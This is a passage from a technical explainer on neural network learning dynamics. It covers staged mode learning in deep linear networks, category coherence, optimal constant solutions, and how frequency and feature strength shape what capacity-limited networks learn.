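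With ε = 0.001, the prediction that the salmon can fly rises to about 0.38 at 2.6τ and then falls back towards 0. It would reach 0.5 if the stages were completely separate. The stages overlap less when the weights start smaller, so with ε = 0.000001 the peak is 0.48.

Gradient descent allows this because it reduces the total error rather than each error separately. The squared error summed over the whole table starts at 12 and falls to 5 after the network learns the uniform mode, to 2 after the animal–plant mode, and then to 0. Learning the animal–plant mode doubles the error on whether the salmon can fly, from 0.25 to 0.5, but it removes the errors on "move" and "roots" for all four items. In a one-layer network, all the contributions grow in proportion, so the positive and negative parts cancel throughout learning and the prediction for the salmon stays near 0.

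Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to children's beliefs that no one taught them, such as that worms have bones. The comparison is loose, but the errors do answer an old objection from psychologists, who had argued that a learner that learns only associations should improve steadily on every fact. This network learns only associations and still gets some facts temporarily wrong. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) describes a possibly related effect, in which networks started from vanishingly small weights temporarily lose diversity in their predictions and their accuracy does not rise steadily.

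### When a category is too weak to find

In a large dataset, unlike in the four-item table, some features occur together by chance, and these coincidences form modes of their own. A real category must be strong enough to stand out from these chance modes.

Saxe and colleagues studied this with a dataset of *N*ₒ items and *N*_f features that contains one hidden category of *K*ₒ items and *K*_f features. An item in the category has each of the category's features with probability *p*. Every other combination of item and feature occurs with a lower probability *q*. The ability of a linear network to recover the category depends on a single quantity, its category coherence:

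$$C = \mathrm{SNR}\,\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the squared difference between the two probabilities divided by the variance of a background feature. The second factor in *C* compares the size of the category with the size of the dataset. If *C* is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category, and its strongest modes have no systematic relation to the true members. The network recovers the category better as *C* rises above 1.

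For example, a dataset might have 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with a category of 40 items and 40 features. If *q* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.4, then SNR = 0.09/0.09 = 1 and *C* = 1,600/1,265 = 1.26. The category is above the threshold although it covers only 4 per cent of the items and each of its features is missing from most of its members. A category of 30 items and 30 features would have *C* = 0.71 and go undetected.

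Saxe and colleagues' claim that a network can easily learn the larger category seems too generous. By their formula, the feature pattern the network finds has a squared overlap of only 0.19 with the true one, where 1 would be perfect. If *p* rises to 0.7, *C* rises to 5.1 and the squared overlap to 0.77. Once *C* crosses the threshold, the network finds some trace of the category, but *C* must be considerably higher for the network to describe the category well.

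The threshold also depends on the amount of data. If the numbers of items and features both grow tenfold while a category's share of each stays the same, *C* also grows tenfold. The formula assumes a large dataset with more features than items. It also assumes that the features have been shifted and rescaled so that background features average zero, which removes the uniform mode.

For nested categories, Saxe and colleagues use the singular value as the measure of coherence. The square of this value equals an item's total similarity to the members of its own category, including itself, minus the item's total similarity to the members of a neighbouring category. If similarity is the number of shared features, the canary's similarity is 3 to itself, 2 to the salmon and 1 to each plant. The animal–plant distinction therefore has *s*² = (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3, and the canary–salmon distinction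 has *s*² = 3 − 2 = 1. Broad categories usually have larger singular values because they add up similarities over more items.

The network can learn intermediate categories before broad ones when some similarities are negative, which is possible if the data code the absence of a feature as −1. If birds and fish tend to have opposite features, subtracting their negative similarity strengthens the bird–fish distinction, and the same negative similarity weakens the category of animals. This is a second possible source of the basic-level advantage, and it does not depend on what the network has learned before naming begins.

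### What the formula assumes about the starting weights

The derivation assumes that the modes already have separate paths through the hidden layer, which is not true of random weights. Saxe and colleagues argued that interactions between modes fade during training, and their simulations from small random weights closely matched the predicted curves.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) describes what happens before the modes separate. The network starts with one layer at zero and the other small and random. At first the error stays almost constant and the predictions stay near zero, but the directions of the network's modes turn towards those of the data. The strengths grow only after this "silent alignment". In units of τ, a mode of strength *s* emerges at about ln(1/ρ)/(2*s*), where ρ measures the size of the starting weights. This agrees with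 the halfway times of Saxe and colleagues when the starting weights are very small. In very large networks with a continuous range of singular values, learning moves smoothly from the strongest patterns to the weakest, without separate steps.

How clearly the stages separate depends on the data and the starting weights. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, considered weights that start at a small random size ε. By the time the weights for the strongest mode reach a size of about 1, those for the next mode have grown to about ε raised to the power 1 − *s*₂/*s*₁. For the four-item table the exponent is 0.35, so if the weights start at 0.001, those for the animal–plant mode have reached about 0.09 when the uniform mode emerges. If two modes were almost equally strong, the exponent would be close to 0 and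 they would emerge almost together.

The formula also describes smooth, averaged training, but in practice networks usually train on a few random examples at a time. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that networks still learn in stages despite the resulting noise, but each mode takes longer to learn.

### Items that occur unequally often

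So far every item has appeared equally often. If an item makes up a larger share of the training examples, it also makes up a larger share of the weight changes. We then have to multiply each item's column of the table by the item's frequency before we compute the singular values. Rubruck and colleagues give the curve for this case:

$$a(t) = \frac{s/d}{1-\left(1-\dfrac{s}{d\,a_0}\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

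Here *a*₀ is the starting strength, *s* is the strength of the mode in the frequency-weighted table, and *d* measures how strongly the mode's input pattern occurs in the data. With one input unit per item, *d* is the frequency of the items involved. The value of *d* affects the final strength, *s*/*d*, but not the growth rate, 2*s*/τ, as *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* also notes.

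Frequency still affects the growth rate, because *s* depends on it. An item with frequency *f* and *K* features that no other item has produces a mode with *s* = *f*√*K* and *d* = *f*, so the final strength is √*K* however rare the item is. The learning time is roughly proportional to 1/(*f*√*K*), so halving the item's frequency doubles the time, while doubling its number of features shortens it by a factor of only 1.4.

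In a one-layer network, the growth rate is *d* rather than 2*s*. The network learns common items before rare ones, and the number of features has almost no effect on learning speed. Item frequency therefore affects learning speed with or without a second layer, but coherence affects it only when there is a second layer.

The curve is exact only under a condition that unequal frequencies easily break. Rubruck and colleagues show that it holds if the input and output similarity matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result. With one input unit per item, this requires items with different frequencies to share no features. All four items in the table share "grow", so showing the canary more often than the others breaks the condition.

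The pattern then changes shape while the network learns it. Suppose the canary appears twice as often as each of the other items. "Fly" is 69 per cent as large as "grow" in the first pattern that the network strengthens from small weights, but 47 per cent as large in the single pattern that gives the lowest error. The network has to adjust the first pattern towards the second, and no fixed set of modes describes both the strengthening and the adjustment.

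Real inputs such as images are correlated in many further ways. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) calls the assumption of uncorrelated inputs "quite strong" and notes that dropping it rules out an exact description of training. A good approximation may still exist. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) conjecture a sequence of patterns and learning times for correlated inputs, in the limit of vanishingly small starting weights. They have not proved the conjecture, but in their simulations it matched the training of two-layer linear networks well, whether or not the matrices in their version of the condition commuted.

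### Networks with nonlinear units

The conjecture comes from a method that Kunin and colleagues designed for nonlinear networks as well. It divides the hidden units of a two-layer network into dormant units, whose weights are still close to zero, and active ones. While the error is on a plateau, each dormant unit turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error, and it grows at a rate set by that correlation, which they call the unit's utility. The first unit to reach a size of about 1 becomes active. All active units then adjust until the error stops falling, and the process repeats with the error that remains.

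In a linear network, the best possible correlation is half the largest singular value of the remaining error, so the method reproduces the order that Saxe and colleagues found. Kunin and colleagues proved that the method matches gradient descent with very small steps and starting weights in linear networks where each input has its own pair of weights. For the other networks, they rely on simulations and partial proofs.

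Kunin and colleagues' main nonlinear example is a network that adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 20. Its hidden units square their inputs. The researchers represented each number by a shifted copy of the same list of 20 values, which they built from three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in order of strength, strongest first, as a linear network would, but the formula for the timing is different. Their lower bound on the waiting time grows with the inverse cube of the strength, so halving the strength multiplies the bound by eight, whereas a linear network would need about twice as long.

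The starting weights also matter more when a unit's output is a product of more trainable weights. In a two-layer linear network, each unit multiplies its input by two trainable weights, and the growth needed to activate the unit depends on the logarithm of its starting size. Kunin and colleagues' threshold for this growth is 6.9 when the starting size is 0.001. In the network that does clock arithmetic, each unit's output is a product of three trainable weights, and the threshold for the same starting size is 999. Doubling the starting size roughly halves that threshold, so a unit with a small lead can become active long before the others.

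This fits a distinction that Zhang and colleagues draw. Linear networks learn in stages because the data contain patterns of different strengths. Networks with squaring units, and a simplified form of the attention layers used in language models, learn in stages because some units start out larger than others. A plateau followed by a sudden drop in error therefore does not by itself show that the data contain a strong pattern and a weak one. The two findings are compatible, since the starting weights can determine which unit grows first while the data determine what it learns.

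For deeper networks, the results cover less of training. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) analysed the best direction for leaving the first plateau after training starts from small weights, in networks whose units output zero whenever their total input is negative. In that direction, the strongest mode in the weights of layer ℓ is larger than any other by a factor of at least ℓ to the power ¼, which is 2 at layer 16. Such a network also begins with something close to a single pattern in its deeper layers, but the result does not establish which patterns follow.

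*The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) studies a different task, in which nonlinear networks learn to generate new data points that resemble a training set of several clusters. The networks learned to produce the dominant cluster first, then added the others one by one, each taking longer than the last. The rank of the first layer's weights (the number of independent patterns they contain) rose each time the network learned a cluster.

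*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to photographs. It assumes that each layer starts from much smaller weights than the one before it and that the layers train one after another. Each layer then amplifies the patterns that correlate most strongly with the label, at a rate that again depends on the strength of the correlation. A pattern becomes learnable only once its correlation exceeds the noise in a finite sample, much as a hidden category must exceed *C* = 1. A procedure based on this theory selects features without gradient descent. When used to tell animals from vehicles with few training images, it did better than networks trained layer by layer for a short time.

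All these results depend on small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same architectures can learn smoothly, without stages, if they start from different weights. When the starting weights are large, Saxe and colleagues' curve no longer applies even to a linear network, and two such networks trained on the same items can end up with different similarities between their representations.

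## Why features shared by every item are learned first but do not tell items apart

In the four-item table, "grow" contributes 4 of the 7 units of the strongest mode's squared singular value, so a linear network learns it first. The Rumelhart network also learned the attributes shared by all eight items first, but these attributes barely shaped its representations. Rogers and McClelland explain separately why such attributes are learned quickly and why they have so little influence.

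The network learns features shared by every item quickly because no item contradicts them, so one item's corrections never cancel another's. It can predict "grow" perfectly while still representing the canary and the oak identically.

A feature shared by every item does little to separate the items' representations because its errors push them all in the same direction. Suppose the correct output for "grow" is 1 for every item, the network currently outputs 0.3, and the weights from two hidden units to "grow" are 0.4 and −0.2. The error is 0.7 for every item, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each item's representation moves by (0.028, −0.014), and the distance between the canary and the oak stays the same. If "move" had the same output and weights, the canary would also move by (0.028, −0.014), but the oak, whose correct output is 0, would move by (−0.012, 0.006), and the distance between them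 would grow.

The push from "grow" also ends early, because once the output reaches 1 there is no error left to send back.

Rogers and McClelland suggest that this could apply to infants, who seem to know very early that unsupported objects fall. A learner that starts with undifferentiated representations would very quickly learn whatever is true of all objects, so having this knowledge early doesn't prove that it is innate, though some psychologists think it is. The simulation shows only that such learning is possible, since its training data contain no falling objects.

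### The uniform mode adds nothing to any distance

For linear networks, we can prove this from the coordinates that Saxe and colleagues derived, √*a* times an item's number *v* in each mode. Subtracting the coordinates of two items, squaring the differences and adding them up gives

$$\|\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\|^2 = \sum_\alpha a_\alpha(t)\,(v_i^\alpha-v_j^\alpha)^2$$

In the uniform mode *v* is 0.5 for every item, so the difference is zero and the mode contributes nothing, however large *a* becomes. These are the contributions at the end of training, when each *a* has reached its singular value:

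| Mode | Final *a* | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal–plant | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Canary–salmon | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Oak–rose | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Squared distance | | 2 | 2.73 |

The uniform mode makes up 41 per cent of the squared length of each item's pattern, but this component is identical for all four items, so it does not tell them apart. The network also learns "grow" earlier than it separates the canary from the oak. When the output for "grow" is halfway to its target, the squared distance between the two is about 0.18, less than 7 per cent of its final value.

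Removing "grow" from the table lowers the largest squared singular value from 7 to 3 and leaves the others at 3, 1 and 1. The squared singular values depend on how many features each pair of items shares. "Grow" adds 1 to that count for every pair, and for every item paired with itself, so it contributes a four-by-four matrix of ones. The numbers in each of the other three modes sum to zero, so multiplying this matrix by any of those modes gives zero.

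By the learning-time formula, the uniform mode now takes 4.31τ to learn instead of 2.98τ. If we instead keep "grow" and add ten more features that every item has, the uniform mode rises to 47 and takes 1.29τ. Neither change affects the distance between any two items at any moment of training.

*Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) analyses a control task in which a matrix of ones has a similar effect. The controller learns, among other things, a series of movements that it makes wherever the target goes. When it is penalized only for missing the target and for effort, the matrix that sets the learning speeds is a multiple of the identity plus a matrix of ones, and the controller learns the average of these movements before the rest of the solution.

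The proof requires a leading mode that is exactly uniform, which happens only when every item has the same total similarity to the dataset. This is true of the four-item table, where each item's similarities add up to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, but real data are rarely so balanced. If we remove the rose, the totals are 6 for the two animals and 5 for the oak, and their values in the leading mode become 0.63, 0.63 and 0.46. This mode now helps separate the canary from the oak, but it supplies only about 2 per cent of their final squared distance. Removing "grow" from this smaller table changes the two strongest modes but changes that final squared distance by only about 0.1 per cent, so the result is no longer exact but is still a very good approximation in this example.

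### Features that most items have

Few features in a real dataset belong to every item, so features that nearly every item has also matter. Let *p* be the share of items that have a feature. If two items are drawn at random, the chance that only the first has the feature is *p*(1 − *p*). The reverse is equally likely, so the feature differs in a share 2*p*(1 − *p*) of all pairs. This share is zero when *p* is 1, small when *p* is just below 1, and greatest when *p* is ½.

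The same quantity, *p*, is the fraction of the error a network can remove without telling any items apart. If the network outputs 0 for every item, the average squared error on the feature is *p*. If it outputs *p* for every item, the error falls to *p*(1 − *p*), a reduction by a fraction *p*.

| Share of items with the feature | Pairs on which it differs | Error that a constant output removes |
|---|---|---|
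| 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |

A feature that 90 per cent of items have distinguishes as many pairs of items as a feature that 10 per cent have. But the network can remove most of its error on the common feature before it has separated any items. Someone who watched only the average error would conclude that the network had nearly learned the feature, although its predictions would not yet distinguish the items that lack it.

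Prevalence also limits coherence. If a feature has prevalence *p*, its covariance with any other yes-or-no feature can't exceed *p*(1 − *p*) in magnitude. This limit is 0.25 for a feature that half of the items have and 0.09 for one that 90 per cent have. Nearly universal features can therefore contribute little to the sets of covarying features that drive differentiation. A feature that half of the items have can covary strongly with others, but it doesn't always do so, as with the feature "red".

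### The best answer that ignores the input

The uniform mode does more than predict "grow". Once the network has learned it, the mode contributes the same seven outputs for every item: 1 for "grow", 0.5 for "move" and "roots", and 0.25 for each of the other four features. These are the averages of the columns of the table. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, called such an answer the optimal constant solution, meaning the single output **c** that gives the lowest average loss over the *P* training items:

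$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{\text{ocs}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{c}}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{y}_i)$$

Here 𝓛 is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For squared error, the best constant output is the average target. For cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving low probability to correct answers, the best constant output is each class's share of the training examples.

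Rubruck and colleagues proved that a deep linear network learns this solution first under certain conditions. These conditions apply to two matrices, one containing the similarity between the inputs of every pair of items and the other containing the similarity between their targets. All entries of both matrices must be positive, and the uniform pattern must be an eigenvector of both, with an eigenvalue that no other pattern shares. The mode that links the average input to the average target then has the largest singular value.

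The proof uses the Perron–Frobenius theorem. A matrix with only positive entries has a single largest eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is the only one whose entries all have the same sign. The uniform pattern's entries all have the same sign, so if it is an eigenvector, it must be the leading one. Rubruck and colleagues show that certain symmetries in the data make it an eigenvector. A balanced family tree has such a symmetry because every item at the ends of the branches occupies an equivalent place.

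The network learns the uniform mode first only if no other mode has the same eigenvalue. Without "grow", the uniform and animal–plant modes are equally strong, so the network learns to tell animals from plants at the same time as it learns the averages, and it has no phase in which it treats all items alike.

### How bias terms break the tie

Most practical networks have bias terms, which are trainable numbers added to a unit's total input for every item. A bias on the hidden units works exactly like an extra input unit that is on for every item, so it is a universal feature on the input side. In the table without "grow", such a bias raises the strength of the uniform mode from 1.73 to 3.87 and leaves the animal–plant mode at 1.73, so the network now learns the averages well before it separates the animals from the plants. This happens even if the bias starts at zero, because training can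 change it.

Bias terms on the output units act even faster. With an output bias, a correction for one item shifts the prediction for another in proportion to **h***ᵢ*·**h***ⱼ* + 1 instead of the overlap **h***ᵢ*·**h***ⱼ* alone. The overlap may be as small as 0.0001 when training starts, so almost all of the early shift is the same for every item.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and four items, the output biases get halfway to the averages in about 17 epochs. Without any bias, the uniform mode in the original table takes 149 epochs to get halfway. Rubruck and colleagues point out that the learning signal for an output bias doesn't depend on the size of the starting weights, while the signal for a hidden bias passes through outgoing weights that are still small.

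### Digits, objects and faces

Rubruck and colleagues looked for the constant phase in nonlinear networks by training convolutional networks on eight randomly chosen classes of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They replaced each digit's usual label with a set of labels at three levels, from labels shared by several digits to labels unique to one digit.

The networks' outputs first changed in the same way for every image. Their distance from the optimal constant solution fell nearly to zero, then grew again as the networks began to tell the digits apart. A third sign came from the correct-rejection score, which measures how close the outputs are to zero for labels an item should not have. In the four-item table, the constant solution outputs 0.5 for "move", so the plants score 0.5 on that label. It outputs 0.25 for "fly", so the three items that can't fly score 0.75. The error is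 largest for the broadest labels. In the convolutional networks, the scores at all three levels approached the values that the constant solution predicts.

The researchers found the same early phase in several other settings:

- eight classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with labels in three levels
- two digits, one of them shown twice as often as the other
- 40 attributes of celebrity faces, some far more common than others

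The last two tasks used ordinary labels, so the effect does not depend on a hierarchy. It appeared with both squared error and cross-entropy. Rubruck and colleagues think this could be a fairness problem, because early in training a network's answers are biased towards whatever is most common.

Bias terms can't be the whole cause, because convolutional networks without them also moved strongly towards the constant solution. The researchers suspected that the images themselves were also a cause. All digits have ink near the middle of the picture, so images of different digits overlap, and this overlap can have the same effect as an input unit that is always on. In the matrix of similarities between MNIST images, one eigenvector dominated the rest and was close to uniform.

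They then built a second dataset in which each class of digit occupied its own region of a larger image. Images from different classes therefore shared no pixels, which removed all correlation between classes. Networks without bias terms did not move towards the constant solution early in training on these images. This is convincing evidence that overlap between inputs contributes to the effect, but the control also changes the task, because the digit's position now identifies its class. Testing images with partly overlapping regions would show whether the constant phase fades gradually as the overlap shrinks.

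### Three days of planets and plants

Rubruck and colleagues also gave the task to people. Ten volunteers trained for about an hour a day on three days. On each trial they saw one of eight planets and had to pick the three plants that belonged to it. Some plants belonged to several planets and others to only one, in the same three-level arrangement that the networks learned. The response buttons changed places on every trial. After a mistake, the volunteers repeated the trial until they chose correctly.

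Early in training, participants often chose the most widely shared plants for planets that did not have them, so their correct-rejection score for these plants fell. The differences between the three levels also changed significantly over the three days. Convolutional networks and linear networks with bias terms showed the same initial fall, but linear networks without bias terms did not. A second group of 46 people, recruited online, learned more slowly but showed the same pattern.

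The resemblance between people and networks does not show that the effect has the same cause in both. Rubruck and colleagues say they cannot determine the mechanism in people, because either the architecture or correlations in the input can produce the effect in networks. They propose experiments that vary how similar the stimuli look, or that record brain activity during learning. The comparison is also only qualitative. The human results seemed closer to a one-layer network's, in which the bias towards common labels was briefer, but people and networks learn on such different timescales that it is hard to draw conclusions from this.

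A simpler explanation is that the early errors may also partly reflect sensible guessing. The volunteers earned a bonus point for every button they got right at the first attempt, so someone who remembered nothing about a planet would have earned the most by choosing the most common plants. A version of the task that let people answer "don't know" without losing points would help to separate guessing from gradual learning.

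### Back to the constant answer for unfamiliar inputs

A trained network's predictions can move back toward the constant solution when its inputs are unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues tested trained networks on inputs that differed from their training data, such as noisy photographs, sketches instead of photographs, and product reviews from different sources. They measured how unfamiliar each set of inputs was by training a small separate model to distinguish it from the training data. Across eight datasets and three loss functions, the more easily this model could tell the two apart, the closer the networks' predictions came to the optimal constant solution.

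Kang and colleagues found that when networks predict a number together with its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty grows on unfamiliar inputs, towards the large value that is the best constant answer. In these networks, then, unfamiliar inputs do not simply make all outputs smaller. Classifiers alone could not show this, because smaller outputs would also make their probabilities more even.

The bias terms are again part of the explanation. In a trained network, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs use. An unfamiliar input produces activity that lies partly outside these directions, so its signal shrinks as it passes through the later layers, and the bias terms determine more and more of the output. The researchers computed what their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks would output if a late layer received no signal, and the result was very close to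 the constant solution. The input signal is also weak early in training, but in that case it is because the weights have not grown yet.

A constant answer can be useful if it is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible choice in a ten-class task, with 1 point for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Naming the same class for every image earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points, so the best constant answer is to decline. As the images became noisier, the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images never declined, because declining is never the correct label, and it earned much less on unfamiliar images.

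Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this fallback, including images altered on purpose to fool a network, and they say they cannot yet predict when it will occur. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) emphasize the opposite failure. A network whose units output zero for negative totals computes a function made of straight pieces. Beyond the training data, the network extends the outermost piece, so its output can grow without limit instead of settling at an average. They observed the same divergence in a network with smoother units.

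The two results probably concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. When a network learns a curve from a single input number, an input can leave the training range only by moving further along a direction that the weights already respond to, so the network's activity grows. An image has thousands of pixels and can also change in directions that the weights do not respond to, and then the signal shrinks.

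### Word frequencies in language models

For a model that predicts the next token, the optimal constant solution is each token's frequency in the training text. Language models seem to pass through this solution during training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 saved versions of models from different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and included Transformers and two other architectures.

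Michaelov and colleagues found that the probabilities the models gave to words first matched overall word frequencies most closely. Later they matched the frequency of a word given the one before it, and then given longer sequences, up to the four preceding words. Meanwhile, the match with overall word frequency declined. A prediction based only on the preceding word is the best single prediction for all contexts that end in that word. The models thus move from one average over all contexts to averages over smaller and smaller groups of contexts. This resembles progressive differentiation, although the study measured predictions and not internal representations.

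Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, searched for a single direction in a model's last hidden layer that the output weights turn into the overall token frequencies. They found one in all four model families they examined. The direction is absent before training. In models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the mismatch between the encoded and true frequencies fell tenfold within a few hundred training steps.

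This direction partly resembles the uniform mode, since any context's representation can contain it and the output weights translate it into an average answer. But the amount in a representation depends on the context. It was high at the start of a passage and fell as the text supplied more information. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, and it rose again when they switched to a different article mid-passage. In one 70-billion-parameter model, it became negative in informative contexts, so the model gave common tokens lower scores.

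Liu and colleagues also changed the share directly while a model with 3 billion parameters was running. Reducing it improved the model's performance on school mathematics problems, and increasing it made performance worse. Changes of the same size in random directions also made performance worse, so the improvement was specific to the direction that carries the token frequencies.

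## How frequency and feature strength combine when capacity is limited

A linear network with enough hidden units eventually learns every mode in its training data, so frequency and coherence only affect how long this takes. A network with too few units has to leave some features out, however long it trains. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived a rule for which features it keeps. In the mixture of tasks they studied, these are the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by the strength of one of its features. (Kunin and colleagues use "utility" for something else, the correlation between one unit's output and the remaining error.)

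### What one more hidden unit adds

In this mixture, each training example belongs to one of several tasks, and task *k* makes up a share π*ₖ* of the examples. The input is a list of random numbers, each with a variance of 1, and a feature is a direction in the space of possible inputs. The correct output for a task is the input's component along each of that task's features, multiplied by the square root of that feature's strength λ. A shared layer reduces the input to *N* numbers, and each task has its own output weights that compute its answer from those numbers.

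Leaving out a feature of strength λ raises the task's average squared error by λ. Only a share π of the examples belong to the task, so the average error over the whole mixture rises by πλ. The lowest possible error therefore comes from keeping the *N* features with the largest values of

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

where *j* numbers the features of task *k*. Suppose a common task makes up 0.1 of the examples and a rare one 0.01, and both have features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. Leaving aside the rest of the mixture, the eight features rank as follows.

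| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.1 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.025 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.011 |
| 4 | Rare task, first | 0.01 |
| 5 | Common task, fourth | 0.00625 |
| 6 | Rare task, second | 0.0025 |
| 7 | Rare task, third | 0.0011 |
| 8 | Rare task, fourth | 0.0006 |

With three units, the network keeps three features of the common task and none of the rare one. A fourth unit goes to the rare task and removes 70 per cent of that task's error. If the rare task were a hundred times rarer than the common one instead of ten, and feature strengths kept falling in the same way, the common task would take about ten units before the rare task got one.

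A network ends up with the features that have the highest utility, but it does not always learn them in that order. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, learning speed depends on frequency times the square root of strength, so the common task's fourth feature (0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025) is learned before the rare task's first (0.01 × 1 = 0.01). A network with four units would first learn four features of the common task and later replace the fourth with the rare task's first. Huang and colleagues' equations leave out this replacement because they assume that the output weights are always the best ones for the current shared layer.

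To test the rule, the researchers trained networks of different widths on 32 tasks, a few common and most rare. The errors matched the prediction. In the simplest version, each task had one feature, and all the features were equally strong, so a network should need *k* units to learn the *k*th most common task. The results agreed as closely as the tested widths could show. Training ten times longer, for a million steps, made no difference to the tasks that had not fit in the network.

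### When frequency predicts the wrong order

In most of these runs, the tasks differed only in frequency. Huang and colleagues then varied complexity as well, and frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning. They count a task as complex if the strengths of its features fall off slowly, so that many features matter. In the most varied mixture, two features covered 90 per cent of the signal for the most common task, while the rarest task needed twelve. The networks learned the third feature of the rarest task before some later features of more common tasks, and utility still predicted the errors well.

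The two tasks in the table show the same reversal if the common task's strengths fall as 1, 1/16, 1/81 and so on, and the rare task's as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The common task's third feature then has a utility of 0.0012, which is lower than that of each of the rare task's first eight features. A task that is complex in this sense needs more units before the network does it well, but each of its later features is also more likely to get a unit.

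### Directions that several tasks share

Huang and colleagues write the total error as

$$L = \mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{M}) - \mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf{U}^T\mathbf{M}\mathbf{U}), \qquad \mathbf{M} = \sum_k \pi_k \sum_j \lambda_{k,j}\,\mathbf{b}_{k,j}\mathbf{b}_{k,j}^T$$

Here **b** is the direction of a feature, the columns of **U** are the *N* directions that the shared layer keeps, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the error of a network that keeps no directions, and the second is how much the kept directions reduce that error.

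Their own tasks are orthogonal, meaning that the features of one task are at right angles to those of every other. Each direction then gets its utility from one task only. But the formula also holds when tasks share directions, and it has a consequence that Huang and colleagues did not derive or test. A direction that belongs to several tasks appears in **M** once for each of them. If it is at right angles to all their other features, its utility is the sum

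$$u = \sum_k \pi_k\,\lambda_k$$

If ten tasks, each with a frequency of 0.01, share one direction of strength 1, that direction has a utility of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, the same as a direction of equal strength used by a single task with a frequency of 0.1. The shared direction would tie for first place in the table and take up one unit. If each task had its own direction instead, all ten directions would rank behind the common task's third feature and would need ten units in total.

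Suppose two rare tasks partly overlap, with a cosine of 0.5 between their directions. The average of the two directions has a utility of 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015, and their difference has a utility of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The average ranks above the common task's third feature and the difference ranks below its fourth, so a narrow network would keep what the two tasks share and lose what distinguishes them. The same arithmetic makes coherent features strong in the Rumelhart network, except that a narrow network never learns the weak patterns that the Rumelhart network learns late.

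A rare task that shares a direction with other tasks still has some disadvantages, because each task has its own output weights, which train only on that task's examples.

### The quantization model

Huang and colleagues' rule refines an older idea. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, wanted to explain why the average error of language models falls smoothly with size while particular abilities often appear suddenly. They made three assumptions:

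- Knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not learned.
- Some quanta reduce the error more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which quanta are useful follow a power law, so that the *k*th has a frequency proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1).

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large learns twice as many quanta. The remaining error comes from the quanta the network has not learned, and once it has learned *n* quanta, this error is proportional to *n*^(−α). In the basic version of the model, every quantum reduces the error by the same amount whenever it is useful, so the utility ranking depends only on frequency and not on strength.

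Michaud and colleagues tested this with 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each task, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, was odd. Wider networks learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency, and each task had an approximate width below which networks did not learn it. The average error fell smoothly with width because it was averaged over many tasks with different thresholds.

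The evidence from language models is much weaker. In the Pythia models, a family trained on the same text at different sizes, the average error fell with the number of parameters to the power −0.083, so doubling the size lowered it by about 6 per cent. The quantization model predicts that the frequencies of the quanta should fall with an exponent of 1.08. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients, as a stand-in for quanta, and found an exponent of 1.24 for the sizes of the groups. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is a weak test of the model. On most tokens, the error also fell at several model sizes instead of one.

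Michaud et al. (2023) thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in indivisible units, or quanta. They also assumed that quanta are independent, although some skills surely build on others, and that larger networks differ only in how much they can store, although they also learn more from the same data. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) derived the power law from a more basic description of data, but concluded that networks probably learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

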